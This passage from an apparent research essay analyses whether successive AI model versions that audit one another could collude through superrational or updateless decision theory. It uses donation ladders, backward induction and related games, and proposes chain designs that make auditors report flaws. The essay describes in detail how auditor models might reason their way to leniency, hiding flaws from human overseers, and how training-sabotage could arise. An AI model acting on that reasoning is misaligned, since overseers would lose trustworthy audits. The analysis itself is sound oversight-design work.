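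He then supposed that the letters state each person's position. No. 1 knows that nobody can give her anything, so she keeps her $2. No. 2 can work this out, and since she will get nothing from No. 1 whatever she does, she keeps her $2 as well. No. 3 can work out what No. 2 will do, and so on down the list. This reasoning also reaches someone in the middle, who might think that little has changed because her predecessor's situation is almost the same as hers.

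Everyone now gets $2. If they had all given, No. 1 would have received nothing and the others $5 each, so knowing the positions helps No. 1 and hurts everyone else. Oesterheld describes this as "lack of knowledge is evidential power". A participant who doesn't know her position can treat her own choice as evidence of her predecessor's, but she can't once she is told her position.

### Solving the running example

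The audit chain is the donation ladder with $2 subtracted from everyone's payoff. Reporting corresponds to keeping the money and leniency to giving it away. In a chain with ten auditors, the totals are:

| | All ten are lenient | All ten report |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | −2 | 0 |
| **Versions 2 to 10** | 3 | 0 |
| **Version 11 (audits nobody)** | 5 | 0 |

A lenient version loses 2 points, and the version that receives the leniency gains 5. An evidential reasoner with another version above it should therefore be lenient if the correlation gap with its predecessor is more than 2/5.

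Suppose first that the ten auditors don't know their positions, and each considers all ten equally likely. Each then has a 90% chance of having a predecessor, so it will be lenient only if the gap exceeds 2 / (0.9 × 5), or about 0.44. Even a chain of two auditors could produce leniency, because each would have a 50% chance of being second and would be lenient if the gap exceeded 0.8, which near-copies might well reach.

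If the positions are known, version 1 compares −2 with 0 and reports. It has no predecessor, so the correlation gap doesn't affect its decision, and evidential and causal decision theory give the same answer. Version 2 predicts this, so P(C|C) and P(C|D) are both zero for it. Its gap is therefore zero, and it reports too. The same reasoning applies to version 3 and every later version.

The versions may be perfect copies apart from their numbers. Because they reason alike, version 2 can predict version 1's choice by working out what it would choose itself if no version were above it.

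A shorter argument gives the same result. If any version in the chain is lenient, one must be the earliest to do so. No earlier version was lenient towards it, so it gets −2, when it could have had 0 by reporting. Any outcome that includes leniency therefore leaves some version worse off than it could have been by acting alone.

This prevents cooperation even under the extensions of superrationality that allowed it in the unequal audit. Fourny's elimination procedure removes every outcome except universal reporting in its first round. Tennenholtz's self-inspecting programs can't support leniency either, because they support only outcomes that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself.

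In Spohn's dependency equilibrium, the probability that version 1 is lenient must shrink to zero, because leniency lowers version 1's payoff by two points whatever it indicates about the others. Suppose that version 2 is lenient with some fixed positive probability *p*. The probability that version 1 was lenient, given that version 2 is, is at most the probability that version 1 is lenient at all, divided by *p*. That also shrinks to zero, so leniency is worth −2 to version 2, and version 2 can't be lenient in equilibrium. The same step applies to version 3 and every later version.

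So the chain owes its protection to having one position with nothing to gain, which the unequal audit lacked.

### The same problem in AI training

*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes a similar chain of *myopic* agents, which care only about their reward in the current step. Some researchers hope that such agents would be safe, because they'd have no reason to behave well now in order to misbehave later. In the example, an agent can press a button that gives it a reward of 1 and reduces the next agent's reward by 10. A myopic agent should press it. But an agent that probably has predecessors, and expects them to reason as it does, may refrain because refraining suggests that they did too. It gives up 1 but avoids losing 10, so a correlation gap of just over 0.1 is enough to make refraining worthwhile.

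In *Training Goals for Large Language Models* (2022), Treutlein suggested letting each model know its position. He considered models that predict text, some of which was written by earlier copies of the model. Suppose a piece of text would exploit a flaw in the training process and make itself the only training example. A model that predicts this text has evidence that its earlier copies predicted it too, in which case the prediction is correct. Copies could sabotage their own training this way even if each cared only about getting its next prediction right.

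Treutlein proposed sorting the models into numbered groups. Group 0 trains only on human-written text, and each later group trains only on the output of groups with lower numbers. The groups may be very similar, but their dependence on one another ends at group 0, which has nothing to gain from superrationality. In the comments, he wrote that a strict hierarchy would break superrationality if the models know their place in it. Another commenter replied that the first step would still have the problem whenever someone asked the model to simulate itself.

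Treutlein also considered models that read their predecessors' output before they reason about superrationality, and thought this might make coordination less likely. In the audit chain, designers could tell version 5 the result of its own audit before it audits version 6. Version 5 would then know whether it had received the 5 points, and its own choice could give it no further evidence about that. It would have reason to report even if it had never thought about versions 1 to 4.

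### What the argument assumes

The chain unravels only under certain conditions:

- The versions' positions are mutually known.
- There is a definite first version, with no other version above it.
- Help passes only from older versions to newer ones.
- The versions reason the chain through to its beginning.
- No version settled on a policy before it knew its role.

The last condition matters because an *updateless* version, which acts on the policy it would have chosen before learning its role, might be lenient even as version 1. The other conditions can fail in more ordinary ways.

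### Do versions know their positions?

Small doubts about who the auditor is do little harm. Suppose version 1 suspects that another model, rather than a human, is auditing it. If the two models were perfectly correlated, version 1 would be lenient only if it thought this more than 40% likely. With a weaker correlation, it would have to be more confident.

The chance that the version above will make a mistake doesn't change a version's best choice, unless the mistake is correlated with that choice. If version 2 is 90% sure that version 1 will misunderstand its position and be lenient, version 2 expects 4.5 points from version 1 whether or not it is lenient itself, so it still does better by reporting.

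Real models have had trouble identifying themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. They named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models could recognise the major families, including their own, but failed to recognise themselves. The versions in an audit chain all belong to one family, so identifying the family isn't enough to establish a version's position. Designers would have to give each version its number, and the version would have to believe it.

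A version below the top might also prefer not to know its position. Oesterheld imagines civilisations that hide their strength partly so that none can tell which is strongest, because a civilisation that knew it was strongest would have no superrational reason to be kind to the others. Designers who want auditors to report should instead announce each version's position as clearly as they can.

### Backward induction from the other end

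Oesterheld compares the unravelling to *backward induction*, the usual argument for defecting in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) contains a proof for a similar repeated game, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to help someone else:

1. In the last round, giving brings the donor −*c* and not giving brings 0, so the donor doesn't give.
2. Now take any earlier round, and suppose that nobody will give in any later round, whatever happens in this one.
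3. The donor's choice then can't affect what she receives later, so she again compares −*c* with 0 and doesn't give.
4. Repeating this step back to the beginning rules out giving in every round.

The argument needs a known last round. If a prisoner's dilemma is repeated forever, *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) shows that many equilibria exist, including some in which both players always cooperate. For example, one player might start by cooperating and then copy the other's previous move, while the other cooperates until someone defects, then always defects.

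An unknown last round can have a similar effect. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs and could talk to each other. They cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through round 15. The researchers first treated this as a departure from backward induction, but later corrected themselves because they hadn't told the models when the game would end.

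An oversight chain unravels from its first version, which already exists, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows how many versions a developer will eventually build. Version 5, for example, needs to know only about versions 1 to 4.

Several standard objections to backward induction are also weaker here. *Cooperative equilibria in the finite iterated prisoner's dilemma* argues that correlated play undermines even the induction's first step, because two evidential twins in the final round still face a prisoner's dilemma against each other and so cooperate. Version 1 has no such partner, because no other version can give it anything, even if their choices are perfectly correlated with its own.

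*Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) discusses another objection, that a player who sees her opponent cooperate in the first round no longer knows what to expect, since a backward inducer wouldn't have cooperated. In the audit chain, a version that saw its predecessor being lenient might also be puzzled, but it would already have its 5 points and no reason to be lenient to the next version.

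Game theorists have also shown that cooperation can survive in long finite games if players aren't sure of one another's rationality. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a 1982 result in which a small chance of meeting a player who isn't fully rational can be enough. A rational player then has reason to keep appearing cooperative, because her partner may respond in kind. An auditor has no such reason to maintain a cooperative reputation if the versions it helps can't help it in return.

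### Who is really first?

Humans must audit the first version in the chain without help from models. If they ask a copy of version 1 to read version 1's logs and summarise any problems, the copy can be lenient, and version 1 can gain from that. If they use an older model instead, that model becomes the first in the chain and needs an auditor itself.

Treutlein's group 0 raises a similar difficulty. He thought any research used as training text would probably be "contaminated" at some point by the output of similar models. A developer might label a model "version 1" even though earlier models wrote part of its training data. This would break the argument only if those models could still affect how well version 1 does, which the label wouldn't show, and if version 1's choices were evidence about theirs.

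### Newer versions that can repay older ones

Philosophers who study what generations owe one another have examined the same structure. In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, Gardiner (2006) considers generations that don't overlap in time. Each can limit its pollution to benefit later ones. Almost every generation would prefer that all generations do so, but the first has no predecessors whose restraint would benefit it. If it pollutes, the second has no reason to hold back, and Gardiner says this has a "domino effect" on the rest.

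The argument changes if generations overlap. In 1995, the philosopher Kevin Sauvé argued that when each generation saves for the next only if earlier ones did, nobody will ever save. Heath (1997), in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice*, replied with a model in which people from different generations are alive at the same time and deal with one another repeatedly. He held that the no-investment result arises only in models without overlap. Gardiner agrees that overlap complicates matters, but doesn't think it solves the basic problem. *Why We Need Future Generations* defends the further view that reciprocity between generations can be direct.

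Model versions often overlap. A developer may keep an older model in service for months after releasing a newer one, and may ask the newer one to review the older one's work or advise on when to retire it. Version 2 could then do something for version 1, so version 1 would have something to gain. If the two chose without knowing what the other had done, their situation would resemble the unequal audit, where the outcome depends on how much each would benefit.

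If version 2 chose second and could see what version 1 had done, the two might collude through ordinary reciprocity. Version 2 might reciprocate because version 3 would treat version 2 well only if version 2 had done so. This arrangement depends on how many versions are still to come. Heath gives an example of how it can fail: some Canadian baby boomers expected younger people to abandon the public pension plan, which gave them a motive to abandon it themselves. A version that expected to be the last would have a similar motive not to reciprocate. When newer versions can reciprocate older versions' cooperation, collusion is therefore easier to sustain if no version is known to be the last.

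Designers can prevent this by giving newer versions no say in decisions about older ones, and by not letting them see which of their auditors were lenient. The first measure has a drawback, because a newer model is often the best available judge of an older one's mistakes.

### Loops

If the end of the ladder joins its beginning, nobody is first. In Oesterheld's *donation circle*, each of six participants can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person round the circle. Each has a predecessor who faces the same choice. If they are similar enough, they all give, and each receives $5. Knowing their positions doesn't prevent this cooperation, because all the positions are alike.

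Ordinary reciprocity can also work in a circle if the game is repeated, for instance if each participant copies what her predecessor did in the previous round. But a participant's good behaviour then has to pass through all five others before it comes back to her, and any one of them can stop it from returning by failing to pass it on. Superrational cooperation depends only on the correlation between each participant and her predecessor, so a longer circle doesn't weaken it.

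An oversight scheme can contain a loop even if humans audit version 1. Suppose that versions 1 to 4 form a chain, but version 4 also checks version 2 for a separate class of flaws. Version 1 still reports, but the other three now form a loop in which version 2 audits version 3, version 3 audits version 4 and version 4 audits version 2. With the running example's payoffs, each of them gets 3 if all three are lenient about the flaws they find. Mutual leniency is still a dependency equilibrium, even though every version has a fixed number that all the others know.

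One solution is to have version 1 check version 2 for the same flaws that version 4 checks for. If version 1's report is enough to trigger corrective training, version 4's leniency doesn't help version 2, and the loop has a first member again. Adding reviewers can therefore create a loop or break one, depending on who reviews whom and for what.

### Copies of one version

The running example treats all copies of a version as one player. In practice, a developer might run many copies of version 3 at once and have them check each other's work.

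Generational roles don't break the symmetry between copies of the same version. Suppose that two copies of version 3 audit each other with the usual payoffs. Both know that they are version 3 and that version 2 came before them, but neither fact distinguishes one copy from the other. They are playing Hofstadter's symmetric game, and they are more alike than any of the friends he asked to play it.

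The risk arises when the copies can benefit one another. If ten copies of version 3 all audit version 4, they may all decide the same way, but none of them gains from another's leniency towards version 4. Their potential gains still depend on version 2, and the chain unravels as before.

To protect audits between copies, designers would have to arrange the copies in a chain of their own, with a human or a separate overseer auditing the first copy. Calling them 3A and 3B would not be enough, because two copies with different names can still help each other equally. A job title does not guarantee different behaviour either. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had swarms of agents build computer games. Some swarms had prescribed roles, and in others one agent acted as chief executive and assigned work to the rest, but neither arrangement made much difference to the games. The experiment tested teamwork,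 not collusion, but it is a reason to check that roles have an effect before relying on them.

### Branching hierarchies

Real oversight schemes may branch, so that one auditor oversees several models and one model has several auditors. Oesterheld's *donation tree* covers this case. Each participant can keep $5 or give $2 each to at least three people further down the list, and nobody knows her own position or whom she could help. A participant with three donors above her can expect $6 if everyone gives. If her choice is equally strong evidence about each of the three, she should give when the gap exceeds 5/6.

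Oesterheld notes that if the participants knew their positions, the tree would unravel like the ladder. The quick argument for the audit chain shows why. The members of any finite hierarchy without loops can be listed so that every auditor comes before the models it audits. If any versions are lenient, one of them comes first on this list. All of its own auditors reported, so it lost something by being lenient and got nothing in return.

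The hierarchy may have many branches and several models at the top, but humans have to audit each model at the top. A large hierarchy is also harder to check for loops. A chain needs only one human audit at the top and a check that no model reports on its own auditor.

### Will versions reason that far?

The unravelling takes one step to reach version 2 but 41 steps to reach version 42. Oesterheld suggests that people with two-digit positions might be able to ignore the chain of defection that starts with No. 1 and think only about their neighbours. No. 42 might reason that No. 41 is in almost the same situation and will probably do as she does. If she cooperates for that reason, people with similar numbers probably will too.

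Suppose there are twelve auditors, and each can follow the reasoning through only the first five positions. Versions 1 to 5 report and versions 6 to 12 are lenient. Version 6 loses 2 points because version 5 reported it, while versions 7 to 12 get 3 points each. This arrangement benefits every lenient version except version 6, and it lasts only as long as version 6 doesn't notice that it is the first lenient version. If it does notice, it reports, version 7 becomes the first lenient version, and the unravelling resumes.

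People often don't carry out full backward induction. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and keep a favourable share, or pass and let the total grow. Under backward induction, the first player ends the game at once. *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (2016) reports that in experiments with long versions of the game, people often pass several times before someone ends it.

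Language models vary widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 of them on a range of games, most of which lasted ten rounds. The prompts stated the number of rounds. In the cooperation games, which included several prisoner's dilemmas, three models behaved as follows:

| | Early rounds | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 99–100% cooperation in round 1 | 57% |
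| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

Only GPT-5 Nano defected in every round, as backward induction recommends, but a model that always defects without doing the induction would look the same. Gemini 3 Pro took the first step of the induction, defecting in the final round, and apparently went no further. However, the larger models in the study played against fixed strategies, such as one that copies the opponent's last move. The best response to that strategy is to cooperate until the final round and then defect, so Gemini's play isn't evidence that it couldn't have reasoned further.

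Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in round 10 raises a different problem, because a player in the last round, like version 1, has nothing to gain by cooperating. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but doesn't rule out that it wasn't inclined to use backward induction. A version 1 with the same disposition to cooperate might be lenient without any superrational reasoning. That wouldn't by itself give version 2 a selfish reason to be lenient too, since version 2 would benefit whether or not it did the same. It is also unclear whether the disposition would carry over to an audit, where cooperating with another model means hiding a flaw from the people in charge.

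Length alone is unlikely to stop a capable model from completing the argument. The observation that the earliest lenient version always loses covers a chain of any length, so the model doesn't have to work through 41 separate decisions, and a designer could put the observation in the prompt. A version far down the chain might still prefer to set the argument aside, as Oesterheld's No. 42 does. Setting it aside is harder in a chain of three or four versions, because every version is close enough to version 1 to see that version 1's position is different.

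## Can versions restore the symmetry by choosing a policy before they know their role?

The chain unravels because version 1 knows that no other version can help it. The main reply is that version 1 should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned its number, when it could have been any version in the chain. This is called *updatelessness*, and Oesterheld makes an exception for it in his analysis of the donation ladder. If every participant is updateless, they can all keep giving even though they know their positions.

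### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*, which the LessWrong forum's reference entry of the same name traces to a 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov. In Oesterheld's version, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails, and nothing otherwise. The question is whether she should pay after the coin lands tails.

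Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. Evidential decision theory gives her no reason to pay either, because she already knows she has missed the prize. Even with an imperfect predictor, the commitment is worthwhile as long as it raises her chance of the prize on heads by more than one percentage point.

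An updateless player pays. She takes the coin's result into account, but responds to it as her earlier self would have wanted. In most decisions this makes no difference. In Oesterheld's example, an apple tastes foul. Anyone setting a rule in advance would choose to throw such an apple away, which is also the best thing to do after the first bite.

Version 1 is like the player who has seen tails. It loses 2 points for certain if it is lenient, and a policy of leniency benefits only a version with an auditor above it that follows the same policy.

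### One strategy for every role

An asymmetric game can be made symmetric by having each player choose a strategy that covers every role before chance assigns the roles. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, which answers objections about cooperation between distant agents, gives this added symmetry as a reason to think that updatelessness strengthens the case for cooperating.

Biologists use the same device to study contests between animals. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) required a strategy to specify what an animal would do both as the owner of a territory and as an intruder. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a general model of such conflicts in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978).

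The simplest case appears in Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*. An animal is in role I with probability *p* and in role II with probability 1 − *p*, and two animals interact only if their roles differ. Each role has two actions, so there are four strategies, such as "fight as owner, retreat as intruder", and one four-by-four payoff table describes the whole game. The first animal is in role I and the second in role II with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the reverse is equally likely, so the two roles count equally whatever *p* is.

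The unequal audit fits this model. There, leniency cost the older version 2 and the newer version 4, and was worth 5 to the other. If both versions choose the same strategy before they know which of them will be older, their payoffs are:

| Strategy | As the older version | As the newer version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient in both roles** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Lenient only when older** | −2 | 5 | 1.5 |
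| **Lenient only when newer** | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| **Report in both roles** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions now have the same strategies and the same average payoffs, so Hofstadter's rule applies and they choose leniency in both roles.

Random roles alone don't produce this result. The versions also need a reason to expect their strategies to match, and a causal decision theorist would still report in both roles.

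If the match is imperfect, the outcome can be lopsided. Suppose the correlation gap is 0.6. A version that plans to be lenient when older gives up 2 in that role but can expect to gain 0.6 × 5 = 3 in the newer role. A version that plans to be lenient when newer gives up 4 for the same expected gain. The versions therefore choose to be lenient only when older. With the same gap but known roles, the newer version's refusal led the older one to report too. An updateless older version is lenient anyway and gets nothing in return.

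### A chain of five

The audit chain works the same way with more roles. Each of the five auditors is equally likely to be any of versions 1 to 5, and each chooses a policy that covers all five positions. The table uses the donation ladder's payoffs. A version gets 2 for reporting, nothing for leniency, and 5 more if its own auditor was lenient.

| Policy | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Average |
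|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All report** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **All are lenient** | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| **Only version 1 reports** | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 |
| **Only version 5 reports** | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4.4 |

Universal leniency doubles the average payoff, from 2 to 4, but version 1 gets 0 instead of 2. Exempting version 1 would lower the average, because version 1 would gain two points and version 2 would lose five. Exempting version 5 instead would raise the average, because its leniency benefits only version 6, which isn't one of the five. If the versions also thought they might turn out to be version 6, universal leniency would be best.

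The auditors also don't need to be perfect copies. An auditor loses 2 by being lenient as version 1, which is one position out of five, and gains 5 from another version's matching leniency, also in one position out of five. Leniency is therefore worthwhile on average if the correlation gap is above 0.4.

### The average or the worst case?

Economists and philosophers have used the same device to ask what a fair society would be like. De Coninck and Van De Putte's *Original position arguments* recounts William Vickrey's 1945 proposal to choose the income distribution that a person would prefer if she had an equal chance of becoming any member of the society. John Harsanyi also assumed equal chances. Someone who reasons this way and maximises her expected payoff chooses leniency in the chain of five.

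John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society, which he called the *original position*, but he thought they would choose differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, his principles allow economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. In the chain, a chooser who cared most about the worst position would report, because the earliest lenient version always loses by being lenient.

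Rawls was writing about social institutions, and a model need not share his caution. But a model that doesn't yet know its role can't choose a policy until it decides how to weigh the roles against each other.

### The remote-controlled cake maker

Even players who agree on a policy in advance may have reason to abandon it once they know more. Oesterheld illustrates this with two agents who will each receive controls for a distant cake machine. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the reverse preference. On day one, they don't know which flavour the machine makes. On day two they find out, and each must press either a button that sends itself some cake or one that sends the other agent 20% more. The two can't communicate, but they reason identically.

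Suppose that an agent can send itself one unit of cake or send the other 1.2 units, that a unit is worth 2 in the preferred flavour and 1 in the other, and that the flavours are equally likely. Three plans then have these values:

| Plan | Agent 1, if vanilla | Agent 2, if vanilla | Each agent's expectation on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each keeps its own cake** | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Each sends cake to the other** | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
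| **All the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour** | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

On day one, both agents prefer the last plan. On day two, they learn that the machine makes vanilla. Agent 1 would now get nothing from the plan, whereas it could get something by keeping its own cake. Oesterheld suggests that the more natural compromise on day two would give agent 1's wishes twice the weight, so each agent would send cake to the other. But judged from day one, both agents do better if they can commit to the original plan.

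Agent 1 is in version 1's position, except that agent 1 still has a reason to cooperate after abandoning the original plan, because exchanging cake gives it 1.2 instead of 1. Version 1 has no such reason, so if it abandons the policy, it reports.

### Was there a moment before the roles?

Unlike the agents in the cake example, model versions may never have had a day one, when they could choose a policy before knowing their roles. This matters most for causal decision theorists, who can restore the symmetry only by actually making a commitment at such a time.

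Oesterheld imagines a player who learns that Omega will copy her overnight and make the copies play a donation game for very high stakes the next day. She cares only about her own money and follows CDT. She should spend the day binding herself to cooperate, because every copy will inherit the commitment. The next morning is too late because she can no longer cause the copies to do anything. For the same reason, her commitment doesn't affect copies that already exist.

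That restriction is severe in an oversight chain, because each version needs leniency from the version before it, but its causal commitments can only affect later versions. Version 3 would benefit if version 2 were lenient, but the developers trained version 2 first, so no commitment by version 3 can shape it. Version 3 might be able to shape version 4, if the developers train version 4 from it, but version 4 can't help version 3 in return.

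A commitment could carry over to every auditor if it were made by a common ancestor, such as a partly trained model from which the developers later trained all five versions. The ancestor would have to foresee the audits, care about the payoffs of the versions it would turn into, and make its commitment survive further training, which the developers control. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents, including several kinds of updateless agent, would choose to preserve their properties over time. An ancestor model has less control than those agents over what it becomes. If version 1 is the ancestor of the others, it gains nothing from the arrangement.

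An ancestor that had never conceived of an audit chain would also have no policy for one. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that become aware of new possibilities after settling on a policy, and lets them revise their starting beliefs as though they had always known of them. But in general, such agents can't both satisfy the post's condition for making good choices in advance and be safe from exploitation.

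An updateless agent doesn't need a real moment of choice. It can act on the commitment it *would* have made. It does need probabilities for the roles it might have had, and with perfect correlation, leniency as version 1 is worthwhile if

5 × P(I am version 2) > 2 × P(I am version 1)

where both probabilities describe its beliefs before it learned its number. A version that thought the two equally likely would be lenient. One that thought it was more than 2.5 times as likely to be version 1 would report, and so would one that considered its number part of what it is, so that it could never have been version 2.

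Common ancestry doesn't determine these probabilities. Two sisters may think alike because they had the same parents and schooling, even though neither ever had a chance of being the other. Likewise, shared training explains why versions' decisions match, but it doesn't imply that any of them was ever uncertain of its role.

The case is different if a developer runs five copies of one finished model and gives each a number in its instructions. Every role then does start from the same model. Training could have a similar effect if it put one model in all five positions and rewarded it for the total payoff. It would favour whatever policy did best on average, whether or not the model reasoned about roles.

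Some commenters doubt that an agent can make up afterwards for a commitment it never made. One reply to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers someone who acts generously today because she thinks her earlier self should have committed to it. The commenter suspects that her generosity is evidence only about what others do in her present situation, and doesn't make it true that her earlier self committed. If that is right, version 1's generosity would give it no evidence about what other versions do, because none of them is in its present situation.

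### Roles that never change

In Gaunersdorfer and colleagues' model, an animal's role may last for life or change, as when an intruder becomes an owner. According to Grafen (1987), *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, this difference determines whether animals have an incentive to respect a convention.

Suppose intruders always give way to owners, territories last a long time and rarely fall vacant, and only owners breed. An intruder that follows the convention will probably never breed, so it loses almost nothing by fighting, even at the risk of death. Grafen calls an asymmetry *divisive* if respecting it would leave some animals permanently on the losing side. Adult size can be divisive, because the smallest animal would always have to give way, but a rule that favours older animals isn't, because a young animal that gives way now can expect to benefit later.

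A model's version number is fixed, like an adult's size and unlike age. Version 1 will never be version 2, so if it follows a convention of leniency, it can't recover what it gives up. If a developer rotated models through the positions, each could expect to benefit from leniency in a later position, and even a self-interested model with no interest in superrationality might follow the convention. Fixed roles remove that incentive, but an updateless version 1 wouldn't need it to follow the convention.

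### Does rationality require updatelessness?

The main argument in favour is that an agent able to change itself would choose to become updateless. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that an agent maximising ordinary expected utility would accept an offer today to become one that will pay in tomorrow's counterfactual mugging. On this view, there is little point in studying AI systems that aren't updateless, because they won't stay that way for long.

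Unlike ordinary participants in the donation ladder, updateless agents also lose nothing by learning their positions. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because even after learning a fact it keeps coordinating with the selves it might have been. This is the worrying part for designers, since announcing the roles would then have no effect.

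The strongest intuitions for updatelessness, however, come from cases that differ from version 1's. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver offers to rescue a woman dying in the desert if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 in town. Being disposed to pay gets her rescued, so she herself benefits. *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls such cases "all-upside". It calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside", because the benefit goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes are real, and its size depends entirely on the agent's prior beliefs. Version 1's leniency is also mixed-upside, so one could accept the argument for paying the driver and still think that version 1 should report.

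The philosopher William MacAskill's "Bomb" case shows how much an updateless agent might have to give up. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* retells it with a player who must take one of two transparent boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and the right one will only cover her home in glitter. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because he predicted that she would see it and take the right one. Many people find it absurd that, under functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, she should take the left box. The justification is that if her policy were to take the left box, it would almost certainly have been empty.

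The same essay offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Perhaps taking the bomb isn't rational, but committing in advance to a policy that includes taking it is. In the chain, version 1's leniency would then be an irrational act that follows from a rational commitment. Whether version 1 is lenient would depend on whether it had made such a commitment, not on how well it reasons now.

Updatelessness also isn't the only way to be consistent over time. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Sylvester Kollin notes that a *sophisticated* chooser, who predicts her own later choices and plans around them, doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. She is still consistent, because she never planned to pay. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, replies that she would still turn herself into someone who pays if she could. Kollin asks why that should count against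 her, and he has a point, because a theory can recommend adopting a different theory in advance without being wrong about what to do afterwards.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai himself writes that he is no longer sure the approach is on the right track. One open problem he lists is that updateless decision theory implicitly assumes agents have no *indexical* values, meaning a concern for oneself in particular. The versions in the running example do have such values, since each cares only about its own payoff. If they cared about the total payoff of all versions, the theory would apply easily, but their shared goals alone would make them lenient. A commenter on Dai's post replies that it is always sensible to commit to caring about one's copies, so an agent that fails to do so is irrational. That again assumes the agent can commit before it knows which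 copy it is.

These arguments leave it reasonable for a capable version 1 to report. They don't make it safe to assume that it will.

### What a designer would have to know

Knowing whether a model prefers causal or evidential decision theory isn't enough to predict what it would do as version 1. Assuming that the later versions' choices match its own, the possibilities include:

| How the model decides | In counterfactual mugging, after tails | As version 1 |
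|---|---|---|
| **CDT or EDT, with no earlier commitment** | Doesn't pay | Reports |
| **CDT, with a commitment inherited from an ancestor** | Pays if the commitment covers it | Lenient if the commitment covers audits |
| **Updateless, with equal chances of every role** | Pays | Lenient |
| **Updateless, but never thought it could be another version** | Pays | Reports |
| **Updateless, and most concerned with the worst outcome** | Doesn't pay | Reports |

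A designer could ask a model about counterfactual mugging, but the answer wouldn't reveal which roles the model thinks it might have had. A model might also say it would refuse to pay and still follow a lenient policy it had learned in training. In the comments on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a co-author suggests that an AI's decision theory may depend on its training process, so a result for one version might not hold for the next.

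The designer would also have to know about versions other than version 1. One version that is certain to report sets off the ordinary unravelling, but not among updateless versions. Suppose version 1 is a causal decision theorist and reports, while versions 2 to 5 are updateless and each thinks it could have been any of those four. They do best if versions 2, 3 and 4 are lenient and version 5 reports. In the donation ladder's payoffs, they then get 0, 5, 5 and 7. Version 2 takes a loss that version 1 refused to take, but the four average 4.25, compared with 2 if they all report.

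This kind of leniency requires two neighbouring versions to share a policy. A designer could block it by ensuring that no two neighbours are both updateless, for example by alternating updateless versions with models that reliably treat their role as settled. But successive versions of one model are the least likely to differ in this way, since each usually inherits most of its training from the one before.

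## Can unequal parties settle on terms without talking?

Two versions that are willing to cooperate still have to settle on what each will do. When their positions differ, several deals may suit them both, and without a communication channel they can't discuss which one to follow. Asymmetry might therefore block collusion even where, unlike in the audit chain, each version could help the other.

### Dividing two kinds of cake

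Oesterheld illustrates the problem with an example called *superrational cake cutting*. Three players who reason alike own some strawberry and vanilla cakes, and each cares only about her own enjoyment. They can send one another any amount of cake, but they can't talk, and each sees what she will receive only after she has sent her own cake. The numbers in brackets show how much each player values her cake.

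| | Preference | Starts with | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | Vanilla, 2 to 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (5) | 2 vanilla (4) |
| **Player 2** | Strawberry, 4 to 1 | 3 vanilla (3) | 1 strawberry (4) | 1 strawberry, ½ vanilla (4.5) |
| **Player 3** | None | 1 strawberry (1) | 2 vanilla (2) | 1 strawberry, 1½ vanilla (2.5) |

Both splits make everyone better off, and so would infinitely many other splits. The first is Oesterheld's example, and player 1 gains the most from it even though she sends nothing to anyone. The other two players prefer the second split.

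A cake owner can't tell what her choice indicates about the others' choices. If player 1 sends player 2 a strawberry cake, she doesn't know whether player 2 is then more likely to send vanilla back, or by how much. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player's C obviously corresponded to the other's C, but nothing the other cake owners can do obviously corresponds to "send half a strawberry cake to player 2". Oesterheld adds that symmetry is a matter of degree, so the right move may still be obvious if one player gains only slightly more than the rest from cooperating.

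### A skewed prisoner's dilemma

Two versions can face the same difficulty when they audit each other. Suppose that when the older version is lenient, it loses 5 and the newer one gains 10, and that when the newer version is lenient, it loses 2 and the older one gains 3.

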